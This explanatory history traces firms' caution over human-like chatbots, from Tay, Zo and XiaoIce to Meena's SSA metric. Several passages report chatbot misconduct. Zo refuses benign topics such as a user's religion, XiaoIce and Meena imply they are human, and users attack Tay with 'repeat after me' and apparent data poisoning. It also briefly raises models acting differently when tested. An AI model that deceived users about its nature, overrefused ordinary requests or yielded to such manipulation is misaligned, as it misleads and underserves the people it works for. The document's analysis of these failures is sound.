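# How Technology Firms Became Wary of Human-Sounding Chatbots After 2016, and How That Shaped What They Released

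## What it means for a machine to imitate human language, and why that worried firms

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Between 2016 and 2022, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI, a San Francisco research company, built chatbots and other writing programs whose output read increasingly like a person's. The companies were often reluctant to let the public use these programs. Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day of its launch in March 2016, after users got it to post abuse. Over the next six years, the companies repeatedly delayed systems, limited who could use them, or kept them in-house.

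They had several reasons, and often more than one at a time. Most of those reasons follow from the way the programs work.

### Predicting the next word

The systems that caused the most concern were language models. A language model is a program that, after training on a large amount of text, can predict the next word (or fragment of a word) in a passage. Given "See you", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary: perhaps 0.3 to "later", 0.2 to "tomorrow" and almost nothing to "carburettor". To write, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage, and predicts again from the longer passage. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

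P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it.

The predictions depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often millions or billions of them. The weights start out random. During training, the computer predicts each word in a passage that a person wrote, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. Nobody has to label or explain the text, so a company can use as much as it can collect. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs and, without being trained to, summarize and translate to a limited degree.

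A company can then train the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This is called fine-tuning, and it is a common way to give a model particular habits. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers usually build an open-domain chatbot, one meant to talk about anything rather than only carry out a fixed task such as booking a table. They start with a huge amount of public conversation, from Twitter, Reddit or film subtitles, and may then fine-tune on small sets of examples that teach specific conversational skills. Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot both came out of this line of work.

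The basic training procedure favours whatever people wrote, good or bad. If a passage opens like an angry forum post, the most likely continuation is more anger, and a model that predicted courtesy would be less accurate. Models pick up stereotypes in the same way. Suppose that in the training text, 80 of every 100 sentences beginning "The nurse said that" continue with "she" and 20 with "he". A good model learns roughly those odds. If its developers then set the program always to choose the most likely word, it will write "she" every time, making the imbalance greater than it was in the training text.

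Dinan and colleagues cite research showing that models amplify prejudice as well as copy it, and they blame design choices along with the data. Cleaning the data helps only partly. In a 2018 experiment they cite, by Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser, a chatbot trained on filtered conversations produced less offensive language of its own but still responded badly to abuse, sometimes aggressively and sometimes in a way that readers could take for flirting.

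### ELIZA and XiaoIce

Older chatbots followed rules written by a programmer instead of learning from text. The best known is ELIZA, built by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He explained in *ELIZA* (1966) that the program scans a sentence for keywords, splits it around them with a template, and fits the pieces into a stock reply. For example, "It seems that you hate me" matches a template containing "you" and "me". The program discards the opening words, keeps "hate", and prints "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it uses a remark without content or something it stored earlier. Anyone who disliked a reply could find and delete the rule behind it. A language model has no such rule to delete, because each word it produces depends on a great many weights.

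Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" and the patient will assume a purpose behind the question, not ignorance of boats. Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, according to a passage from his 1966 paper quoted in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024). Others knew it was a program. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. She may have felt she had a listener, or she may just not have wanted her boss reading over her shoulder. Weizenbaum took the first, more troubling view and later wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The evidence is thin. Berry and Ciston (2024) found signs in the MIT archives that he had tidied up his famous sample conversation before publishing it, and Shrager notes that he never used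 ELIZA for the research on users that he had in mind. Still, the tendency to read understanding into a program's words is now called the ELIZA effect. Shrager argues that this tendency is normal, because people assign meaning to what they hear all the time and could not hold a conversation otherwise. If that is right, telling users that they are talking to a program will not stop them from reading understanding into its words.

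XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in May 2014, falls somewhere between hand-written rules and language models. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) is the developers' own account. At first XiaoIce searched a store of conversations, many of them from social networks and public forums, and returned a line that seemed to fit, without composing anything new. In 2017 Microsoft added a component that generates replies word by word, but about 70 per cent of the replies still came from XiaoIce's own past conversations. The engineers kept hand-written rules for most fixed tasks because they wanted the behaviour to stay predictable.

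Microsoft designed XiaoIce as a companion. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) contrasts "social chatbots" like it, meant to meet a need for affection and belonging, with earlier chatbots, whose makers wanted them to pass for human in a test. Microsoft gave XiaoIce the persona of an 18-year-old girl and judged it by the length of its conversations. By July 2018 these averaged 23 turns, against 9 for conversations between people in Microsoft's user study. Users turned to it when they were heartbroken or had lost a job, and often told it "I love you", according to a passage quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*.

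The number of people who used XiaoIce is less certain. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) put it at some 40 million. Fortune (2016) reported that XiaoIce had 40 million followers on the social network Weibo and chatted with 15 million of them, so the larger figure may include many people who never chatted with it.

Microsoft considered XiaoIce a success and tried the idea on Americans with Tay. Conditions in China may have made the design look better than it was. Fortune pointed out that XiaoIce had learned from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried to goad it into abuse. That is a reasonable guess, but the developers also filtered XiaoIce's stored conversations and wrote safe replies by hand.

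XiaoIce was not fully open about being a machine. Zhou and colleagues insist that developers should never confuse users about whether they are talking to a machine. Yet in the first sample conversation in their paper, a new user asks XiaoIce whether it is human, and it answers that he will know after chatting with it more.

### Five separate worries

Firms had five risks to fear from programs like these. The risks overlap in practice, but a remedy for one can be useless against another.

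A chatbot that imitates human language may repeat the worst of what people say. For example, when a customer asks about a late parcel, a shop's chatbot might answer with a slur about the courier's nationality because similar sentences were common in its training text, even though no employee wrote the slur and the customer did nothing to invite it. A chatbot can also offend by agreeing. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "I agree with you!", which is harmless by itself but offensive as a reply to a hateful remark. A filter that checks each reply in isolation will let it through.

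People may mistake the system for a human. A retired man, for example, might get a call about his pension, chat for ten minutes, and give his date of birth without ever learning that he was talking to a program. The obvious remedy is disclosure, or telling people they are dealing with a machine.

Disclosure does much less for users who know a chatbot is a machine and see a mind in it anyway. A woman might read "I am an automated assistant" on her screen every evening and still stay up late because she thinks the program would be lonely without her. Attributing human feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism. Zhou and colleagues quote a XiaoIce user who came close to this when she told the program that she knew it was a bot but was glad of its company.

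Other people may use the system to deceive on a large scale. For example, someone with a grudge could use a language model to write 5,000 false reviews of a rival's restaurant in an afternoon, each in a different voice. Text written by a machine is called synthetic text. Because the reviews can be polite, a filter for offensive language would not catch them. Deliberately using a model to harm or deceive others is called misuse, as opposed to harm that the model does unprompted. OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as its reason for holding back the full GPT-2 in 2019.

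Reputational risk is the harm a firm expects to its name and business if its system says something offensive, false or disturbing. If a bank's chatbot made a joke about death to a new widow, a screenshot could be in the newspapers by evening with the bank's name in the headline. This risk does not closely match the harm to the public. A stupid remark that injures nobody can bring weeks of bad press, while false reviews generated by a model could ruin a restaurant without anyone tracing them to the company that made it. So when a firm said it was being careful, it might have been protecting the public, itself, or both, and outsiders often found it hard to tell which.

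A firm's control over a released model depends on who holds the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model unobserved on their own machines and fine-tune it, including on examples that undo the firm's precautions. The firm cannot take back the copies. Alternatively, it can keep the weights and offer access through an application programming interface (API). Users then send text to the model over the internet and receive its output, and the firm can refuse or cut off anyone. A firm can also publish a model more slowly through staged release, putting out smaller versions first and larger ones later, and studying the effects in between.

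### What "safety" meant at the time

Researchers and firms discussed much of this as "safety", by which they mainly meant offensive output, bias and misuse. Dinan and colleagues, who worked at Facebook and several universities, defined the word more narrowly for chatbots. A bot was unsafe if it produced harmful language, went along with harmful language from a user, or gave bad advice when something serious was at stake. They illustrated bad advice with a case from a 2018 study of voice assistants. A participant told Apple's Siri about taking the painkiller OxyContin and going out that night, and asked how many drinks would be all right. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock. The participant concluded that drinking was fine until ten, a mistake the researchers rated as potentially fatal.

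Dinan and colleagues conceded that "safety" was still ill-defined, since people in different cultures and at different times disagree about what is offensive. Their definition also left out some harms that others would have included, such as leaks of personal information and worse performance for some groups of users.

In 2026 the word often refers to another danger, that training might give a model a goal its makers did not intend and that a capable model might then act on it, perhaps behaving well in tests and differently elsewhere. Researchers had written about this before 2016, but it becomes pressing only with systems that can plan and carry out long tasks. The chatbots of 2016 to 2022 mostly produced text, one reply at a time, and the harm they did came through people who read or used that text. Testers could find many of the faults that worried firms by provoking the system and reading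 its replies. A hidden goal is harder to find this way because the replies may look fine.

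## Tay: how users turned a chatbot against its maker

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team built Tay as an American counterpart to XiaoIce. They meant it to entertain people aged 18 to 24, and had it use memes, emoji and the slang of a teenage girl. It ran on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Because Tay failed in public, outsiders could document what it posted. The usual lesson drawn from Tay, that a chatbot which learns from the public will learn the worst from it, depends on what went wrong inside the program, which outsiders know much less about.

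### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Engineers trained Tay on anonymized public data, and professional comedians wrote some extra material, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would also record its conversations to adapt its speech to particular people.

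Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, wrote in an apology that the company had prepared Tay with "a lot of filtering", user studies with varied groups of people, and stress tests meant "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". That is a slightly odd aim for a stress test, because a tester who wants to know whether a chatbot is pleasant behaves very differently from one who wants to make it post something vile. But Lee also wrote that the team had prepared for many types of abuse, and Tay gave safe, prewritten answers on some hot topics, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

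Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016. For a few hours it made small talk and weak jokes. Then someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for organized trolling, posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Users found that if they told Tay "repeat after me", it would post whatever they typed next. Tay soon praised Hitler and called for genocide. It also insulted Zoë Quinn, a game developer often targeted in the online harassment campaign Gamergate.

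Just after midnight Tay posted that it needed sleep, and Microsoft took it offline. It had been running for about 16 hours and had posted more than 96,000 times, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). That is about 100 posts a minute. Staff deleted many of the worst posts, but people had already taken screenshots.

Azeem Azhar, an AI commentator quoted in Fortune (2016), thought Microsoft could easily have avoided this by blocking a list of terms, narrowing the range of replies, or having people check Tay's posts for the first few days. Checking the posts would have been more work than it sounds. If one moderator could check ten posts a minute, Microsoft would have needed ten working at once to keep up. It could have afforded that, or let Tay answer more slowly.

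Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. On 24 March, it first attributed the problem to how Tay learned: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The same day, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported. On 25 March, Lee took full responsibility. He wrote that a group of people had exploited "a vulnerability" in a coordinated attack, and that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious users.

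Tay came back online by mistake five days later, on 30 March. It posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then began repeating the line "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. The posts swamped the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to Fortune (2016). Microsoft said in a statement that staff had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing, as quoted in The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016). The company made the account private, and Tay did not return.

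### What Microsoft confirmed and what others inferred

Lee did not identify the vulnerability. Reporters noticed this at the time, including Vanian (2016) in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Most outsiders concluded that it was the "repeat after me" command, and they had good evidence. The Verge searched Tay's posts and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had dictated. This explanation also fits Lee's apology, because a command that lets any stranger write a company's posts is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense of the word.

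Much later, a security guide from Microsoft's Azure cloud business did name the function. But IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* reported that nobody outside Microsoft knew whether engineers had built it in or Tay had learned it.

Copying does not explain everything Tay posted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The user had not asked it to repeat anything. Many writers concluded from replies like this one that Tay was learning from its abusers as it went along. IEEE Spectrum stated this as fact, and so did Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*. According to the paper, Microsoft added every new conversation to a database and Tay retrained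 itself on each one, with no filter on what it learned.

This is possible, but the Gervais reply is weak evidence for it. A program that builds sentences from a large store of public text could easily connect Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism without any help from trolls. Tay was also inconsistent. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cancer" and wrote "i love feminism now", and it both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity. That looks more like a program drawing on many people's remarks than one repeating a single group's views.

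Showing that Tay learned from its attackers would require finding a phrase Tay did not use at first, then showing that users sent it the phrase and that Tay later used it with someone who had not asked for it. Neither IEEE Spectrum nor Rivas and colleagues did this. Microsoft had the records, but when BuzzFeed News asked how Tay worked, the company said the technology was "part of the special sauce".

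Some evidence, however, supports the theory that users corrupted the data Tay learned from. Microsoft had advertised a chatbot that learned, and its first statement after the failure referred to learning. It later endorsed the theory in a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems, which it released in October 2020 with MITRE, a non-profit research organization, and 11 others. *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the catalogue, whose *Case Studies Page* lists Tay under "poisoning", which means corrupting the data that a model learns from.

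The entry for Tay cites only Lee's apology and the IEEE Spectrum article. The apology does not describe poisoning, so the only cited support for that claim is the magazine's inference. However, Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported that Microsoft had drawn on its own experience with Tay, so people who knew the system may have approved the entry. The Azure guide is weaker evidence because it calls Tay an early example of data poisoning but then describes users forcing it to repeat things, which is a different fault.

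Tay may well have learned some abuse from its users, though nobody outside Microsoft has shown that it did. Either way, many of the worst posts came from users telling it to "repeat after me."

It is hard to tell from a chatbot's posts what produced them. After Gamergate supporters spent hours pressing Tay to take their side, it began giving almost identical replies that condemned the campaign. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took this as a sign that staff had stepped in. They may have, but the replies could also have been among the answers Microsoft wrote before the launch.

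### Echoing, learning and answering

These faults need different repairs, so it matters which one Tay had. Suppose someone types, "Repeat after me: the moon landing was faked," and a chatbot posts the sentence. It has only copied the text. Its weights have not changed, so the next person who asks about the moon landing will get the usual answer. The developer can remove the command, or at least put copied text through the same filter as the chatbot's own writing. A list of blocked words would be a poor substitute because it would catch a slur but miss the sentence about the moon landing, in which every word is harmless.

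Now suppose that the chatbot learns from its users and that its replies follow the proportions in its data. It starts with 10,000 remarks about the moon landing, of which 10 call it a fake, so it has a 0.1 per cent chance of saying so. Then 500 people each send it 20 more remarks calling the landing a fake. The chance becomes

(10 + 10,000) / (10,000 + 10,000) ≈ 50 per cent.

The damage now reaches people who had nothing to do with the attack, such as a child who asks the chatbot for help with homework. Removing a command will not undo it. The developer has to control what enters the data. If the program counted only one remark per person, for example, the same 500 people would raise the chance to

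(10 + 500) / (10,000 + 500) ≈ 5 per cent.

Pandorabots, a company that runs chatbots, had a stricter rule, under which its chatbots could remember details within one conversation but a human supervisor had to approve anything they carried over to other people. Lauren Kunze, its chief executive, explained this rule in Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, and added that 4chan users had organized several failed attempts to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* later advised developers to assume that their training data had been poisoned, and to learn to detect malicious entries and recover from them. The simplest way to recover is to restore a clean earlier copy of the model.

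A hostile question can draw a bad reply even from a chatbot that has no repeat command and learns nothing from its users. If someone asks, "Why did NASA lie about the moon landing?", a language model may accept the premise and supply reasons. Guarding the training data will not prevent this. The developer can check each reply together with the question, pay people to provoke the system before release, and train the model to challenge false premises.

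OpenAI made a similar distinction when it released the full GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that users could not easily poison a finished model, but that malicious prompts were a greater risk.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in a similar way in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X, formerly Twitter. xAI apologized and blamed a change to the code that passed instructions to the model. The company said that for 16 hours this code had made Grok too susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Grok's instructions were to reply like a human, reflect the tone of the post, and not be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. xAI removed the code and said the underlying language model was not to blame.

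If that is right, Grok went along with the people who provoked it because xAI had instructed it to, not because it had learned from them. xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of code and not its main product. But unlike Lee, it published the instructions it blamed, so outsiders could judge the explanation.

### Zo and the subjects it would not discuss

Microsoft kept working on open-domain chatbots after Tay. "We won't back down," David Forstrom, its director of conversational computing, told a reporter in October 2016, calling Tay "a learning experience". By the end of the year Microsoft had released Zo, another chatbot with the manner of a young woman, first on Kik and later on Messenger, Skype and other services. Zo used the technology of XiaoIce and its Japanese counterpart, Rinna.

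Microsoft announced that Zo learned from people but had "strong checks and balances in place to protect her from exploitation". The most noticeable check was that Zo refused to discuss certain subjects. It would not even tell a reporter how many elected representatives sat in Congress, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Zo chatbot refuses to talk politics*. After three questions about the far right and the Nazis, it said "Bye!" and ended the conversation.

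Xuedong Huang, a senior Microsoft engineer, told a conference in March 2017 that "we didn't do a super, super good job" with Tay (Wheelwright, 2017, *One year after Tay, Microsoft is still big on bots*). He thought the company was doing much better with Zo.

Zo's refusals hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A writer for Quartz talked to Zo on and off for more than a year. When she typed "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she typed "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but readily chatted about going to church on Sunday. These are one person's conversations, but the pattern occurred repeatedly, which suggests that the filter reacted to particular words regardless of context.

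The writer noticed that nearly all the blocked subjects matched what trolls had sent Tay. Microsoft would not explain why "bar mitzvah" triggered a refusal, but it softened some of Zo's reactions shortly after Quartz asked for comment.

The filter also let things through. In 2017, when a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare, it said in its fourth message that the Quran was "very violent". A filter that checks only the user's question for sensitive words will probably find none in a question about healthcare, so it won't stop the reply. The remark didn't take a coordinated attack, and Microsoft said it had seen none against Zo.

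Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that such answers were rare and that it had acted to stop them. Its stated objection was that they would not encourage people to keep talking to Zo, which concerns the product more than any harm to Muslims. Microsoft kept Zo running until 2019.

### The 2018 guidelines and DialoGPT

By 2018 Microsoft was also selling other companies tools for building chatbots. Some 1.2 million developers had signed up for its ready-made AI services, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft's conversational AI has come a long way since Tay*. In November of that year Microsoft published ten guidelines for people who built conversational AI. Developers should tell users that they were talking to a bot, pass them to a human when the bot could not handle a request, and guard against misuse, partly by limiting the bot to its job. A bot that takes pizza orders, for instance, does not need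 to discuss race or politics. Limiting a bot in this way is much less useful advice for anyone building an open-domain chatbot like Tay.

A year later Microsoft had almost finished such a chatbot but chose not to release a complete version. Its researchers had trained a language model, DialoGPT, on 147 million conversations from Reddit. In tests with human judges, its replies to a single message came close to human quality. Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019) announced the release of the training code and the weights for three sizes of the model (117 million, 345 million and 762 million weights), but not the decoder, the code that turns the model's predictions into a reply.

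Microsoft released DialoGPT without a decoder, which the model needs to hold a conversation. But Microsoft itself pointed out that others had already written decoders, including one from the AI company Hugging Face that was only ten lines long, so leaving it out could hardly have stopped anyone who wanted to misuse the model. The omission mainly meant that anyone who wanted a talking chatbot had to assemble it themselves, and Microsoft did not have to run one under its own name.

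Microsoft said the DialoGPT project was meant to help researchers study this kind of training, and "accordingly it is released as a model only". The company warned that DialoGPT could produce offensive replies and might agree with unethical statements, and said that studying these faults was a major motive for the release. It added that nobody should take inappropriate output as the view of Microsoft or the paper's authors.

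The announcement does not mention Tay, and Tay may not have prompted the disclaimer. Microsoft had reason to write one after apologizing for Tay's praise of Hitler, but researchers already knew that models trained on Reddit could be offensive, and a careful team might have taken the same precautions if Tay had never existed. The disclaimer does show that Microsoft was thinking about reputational risk.

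### How far Tay influenced other firms

The clearest statements about Tay's influence come from Microsoft itself. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, argued that designers needed principles that would let them control the AI they created. "As designers of AI, it's our responsibility," he said. IT Pro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* presented his remarks as a lesson from Tay. Executives often describe failures as lessons, so the remarks alone are weak evidence. The subjects Microsoft blocked Zo from discussing are better evidence, because the company accepted a worse product to block them.

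Tay became a widely known example outside Microsoft of how users could misuse a chatbot. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people who might misuse a language model by their skill and resources, and called Tay a "canonical example" of the harm that unskilled users could do. They concluded that companies would have to design future products with malicious users in mind. Their account also included the unproven theory that trolls had effectively poisoned Tay's dataset.

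Tay supported a narrow point in OpenAI's argument, that people with no technical skill could do damage. This does not mean that OpenAI held back GPT-2 because of Tay. The misuse it feared would mostly hurt people outside the company, through fake news, for example, or emails in someone else's name. Tay's users had insulted Quinn and others, but much of the fun was in making Microsoft look foolish.

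In 2021, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook and elsewhere used the term "Tay effect" for cases in which a chatbot produces harmful content itself rather than going along with a user's. The term fits the Gervais reply reasonably well, but it fits poorly with the many posts that users had dictated to Tay word for word.

Some Google staff also reportedly cited Tay when the company was deciding what to do with its own chatbots. If so, this is the closest thing to evidence that Tay affected another firm's decision about a release. But the account comes from press reports years later, not from anything Google published at the time, and people looking back may overstate a famous failure's influence.

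Most of the evidence shows that other firms remembered Tay, but not that they would have released more without it. Even Microsoft, which Tay had hurt most, made another open-domain chatbot available to teenagers within a year and put one into Bing in 2023.

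## Measuring how human a chatbot sounds

Microsoft's trouble with Tay and Zo was mostly about what a chatbot should not say. Researchers at Google were working on a more basic problem, that open-domain chatbots often made no sense. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Meena, a chatbot Google announced that January, and proposed a numerical measure of how human a chatbot's conversation was.

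Meena was a single language model with 2.6 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2. Google trained it on 40 billion words of public conversation from social media. Each training example was a reply with up to seven of the messages before it. The engineers removed messages from accounts with "bot" in the name and messages that a commercial filter rated as potentially offensive. Training on the remaining 867 million examples took 30 days on 2,048 processor cores.

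Chatbots like XiaoIce combined many parts that engineers had designed by hand. The field was divided over whether a developer could instead make one model bigger, and the researchers wanted to find out.

### Perplexity

To compare versions of Meena, Google needed to know how well each one predicted what people would say next. The usual measure is perplexity. It starts from the probability that a model gives to a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. That product shrinks as a text gets longer, so the formula takes the number of words, n, into account:

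perplexity = P(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave the three words of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), Google's announcement of Meena, describes perplexity as the number of choices the model is picking from. In this example, the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

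Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 1. The best version of Meena scored 10.2 on conversations it had not seen in training. It worked with a vocabulary of about 8,000 word fragments, so a model that guessed blindly would have scored about 8,000. (Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide text up in the same way.)

Training a model to predict the next word already lowers its perplexity, which a computer can calculate in minutes without anyone reading the replies. But a program that predicts the next word well may not be good to talk to. Researchers had found that other automatic scores for chatbots, such as the number of words a reply shares with a reference answer, matched people's opinions poorly.

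### Sensible and specific

Google therefore paid people to read the replies. For each one, a rater first decided whether it made sense in context. A reply did not make sense if anything about it seemed confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, the rater then decided whether it was also specific to the conversation. Replies that did not make sense could not count as specific. When someone says "I love tennis," the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would also fit many other remarks. A reply about Roger Federer would count as specific.

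A chatbot's sensibleness is the percentage of its replies that are sensible, and its specificity is the percentage that are specific. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the average of the two.

The second question is there to catch chatbots that play safe. Google built one as a demonstration and named it GenericBot. It answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70 per cent of its replies sensible, which beat the 62 per cent for Microsoft's DialoGPT. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, however, while 39 per cent of DialoGPT's were. So the scores were

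GenericBot: (70 + 0) / 2 = 35 per cent

DialoGPT: (62 + 39) / 2 ≈ 51 per cent

which puts the two in the right order.

"Specific" and "sensible" are matters of opinion, and raters agreed only 76 per cent of the time about sense and 66 per cent about specificity. Google had five people rate each reply to even this out. As a check, it also asked raters whether a reply looked like something a person might write. Across the chatbots and the human replies, the share judged human-like rose and fell almost exactly with SSA.

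Google measured SSA in two ways. In the first, Meena and some of the other chatbots replied to the same 1,477 exchanges of one to three messages, some taken from old Turing-test contests. This made the chatbots easy to compare, but the exchanges were mostly small talk about hobbies and opinions. In the second, people chatted with each system about whatever they liked for 14 to 28 messages. Google collected about 100 of these conversations for most systems and 300 for DialoGPT.

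In free conversation, people talking to each other scored 86 per cent. Their remarks made sense 97 per cent of the time but were specific only 75 per cent of the time, because people also often give vague replies such as "ok". The basic version of Meena scored 72 per cent and the full version 79. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two older chatbots, both scored 56. DialoGPT scored 48, but Google had to write the decoder that Microsoft had left out, so Microsoft's own version might have scored higher.

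XiaoIce came last with 31 per cent. The comparison was unfair, as Adiwardana and colleagues partly admit. Google's volunteers mostly shared one account, which confused XiaoIce's record of who it was talking to, and XiaoIce's developers said the public version at the time was a reduced one. The volunteers still reported that XiaoIce came across as empathetic and had a personality, qualities that SSA does not measure, even when its replies were generic or made no sense.

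### Why the correlation mattered

Google compared eight versions of Meena that differed in size, design and length of training. The lower a version's perplexity, the higher its SSA in free conversation. The relationship was nearly linear, and differences in perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93).

This was the most important result in the paper. If the trend continued, a developer could get from 72 per cent to the human score of 86 just by making the model better at predicting the next word, without writing rules for telling a joke or changing the subject. Meena already did some things that nobody had programmed. When told that cows were smart, it said it had heard that one went to Harvard and studied "bovine sciences". When asked whether horses went to Harvard as well, it answered that they went to "Hayvard". The researchers could not find the joke in the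 training data.

The result also let Google's engineers use perplexity as a target. They could try out a design, check its perplexity, and keep what worked without waiting for raters. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that they would keep lowering perplexity through better algorithms and designs, and with more data and computing power, which a company like Google could buy in large amounts.

The evidence was weaker than an R² of 0.93 suggests. Eight versions of one model, trained on the same conversations, cannot show that the pattern holds for chatbots in general, and Adiwardana and colleagues said it was unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. The last seven points of the final score also came from changes other than better prediction. A change in how the program picked its words added two points, bringing the score to 74 per cent. The basic model still often repeated itself.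 In one conversation it kept saying that it would love to go to Japan while the user accused it of lying, and about a third of its conversations had similar repetition towards the end. The full version added filtering and a hand-written rule that deleted repetitive replies, which together raised the score to 79 per cent.

Google tested this idea further with its next chatbot, LaMDA. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 137 billion weights, about 50 times as many as Meena had, and tested them on the same 1,477 exchanges. Bigger models, which were better at prediction, generally gave more sensible and specific replies. Fine-tuning on conversations that people had rated improved the replies further, raising the sensibleness score to 92.3 per cent. Thoppilan and colleagues thought that matching this score through size alone might require a model several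 orders of magnitude larger.

### What SSA does not measure

Adiwardana and colleagues wanted chatbot makers to work on the quality of conversation rather than on fooling people, so Google told its raters beforehand that they would be chatting with an experimental chatbot. The raters were not trying to find out whether they were talking to a machine, so Meena's score of 79 per cent does not show how often, if ever, it could have passed for a person.

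The score could still go up when a chatbot pretended to be a person. In one of the paper's examples, a conversation about Fiji, Meena replies that it has been there once and hopes to see the other speaker go back. The reply got full marks for sense and specificity. That rating is fair in that a person who had been to Fiji might well say this, but Meena had not been anywhere. An honest reply that it was a program and had never travelled would have been no more specific and would have sounded much less human.

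SSA does not measure safety either. Suppose a user writes, "My new neighbours are from Poland," and a chatbot answers, "Better count your bicycles, then." The reply makes sense and is specific to what the user said, so a rater who followed the instructions would have to give it full marks. Google also never encouraged its testers to provoke the chatbots, so a program as easy to goad as Tay could have scored well.

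Two years later, Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that a chatbot could score highly on quality and still be unsafe for users. They found that making the model bigger did little for safety unless they also fine-tuned it for safety. They explained this in terms of perplexity, since a model that gets better at predicting what people say also gets better at predicting their insults.

Google therefore understood how to make Meena more human-like, but could do so without making it any safer. The full version had an extra filter for sensitive or toxic replies, but the paper gives no figure for how well it worked. Adiwardana and Luong said there was no public demonstration because safety and bias were difficult problems.

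### Turing tests

In a Turing test, judges must decide which speaker is the person, which Google's raters never had to do. In the game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that around the year 2000, judges would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, although many people remember it as the test's pass mark.

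For decades no program came close to passing as human. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which programs tried to fool a panel of judges, never awarded its grand prize and ended in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Mitsuku won the contest's smaller annual prize five times. Contestants often tried to avoid detection by staying vague, which was one of Google's reasons for making specificity half of its score.

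Language models did much better. In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with either a person or a program and then guessed which it was. When the partner was a program, they were right only 60 per cent of the time. But a game with one partner makes it easier for programs to pass as human, because a trusting player who calls everybody human will misjudge every program.

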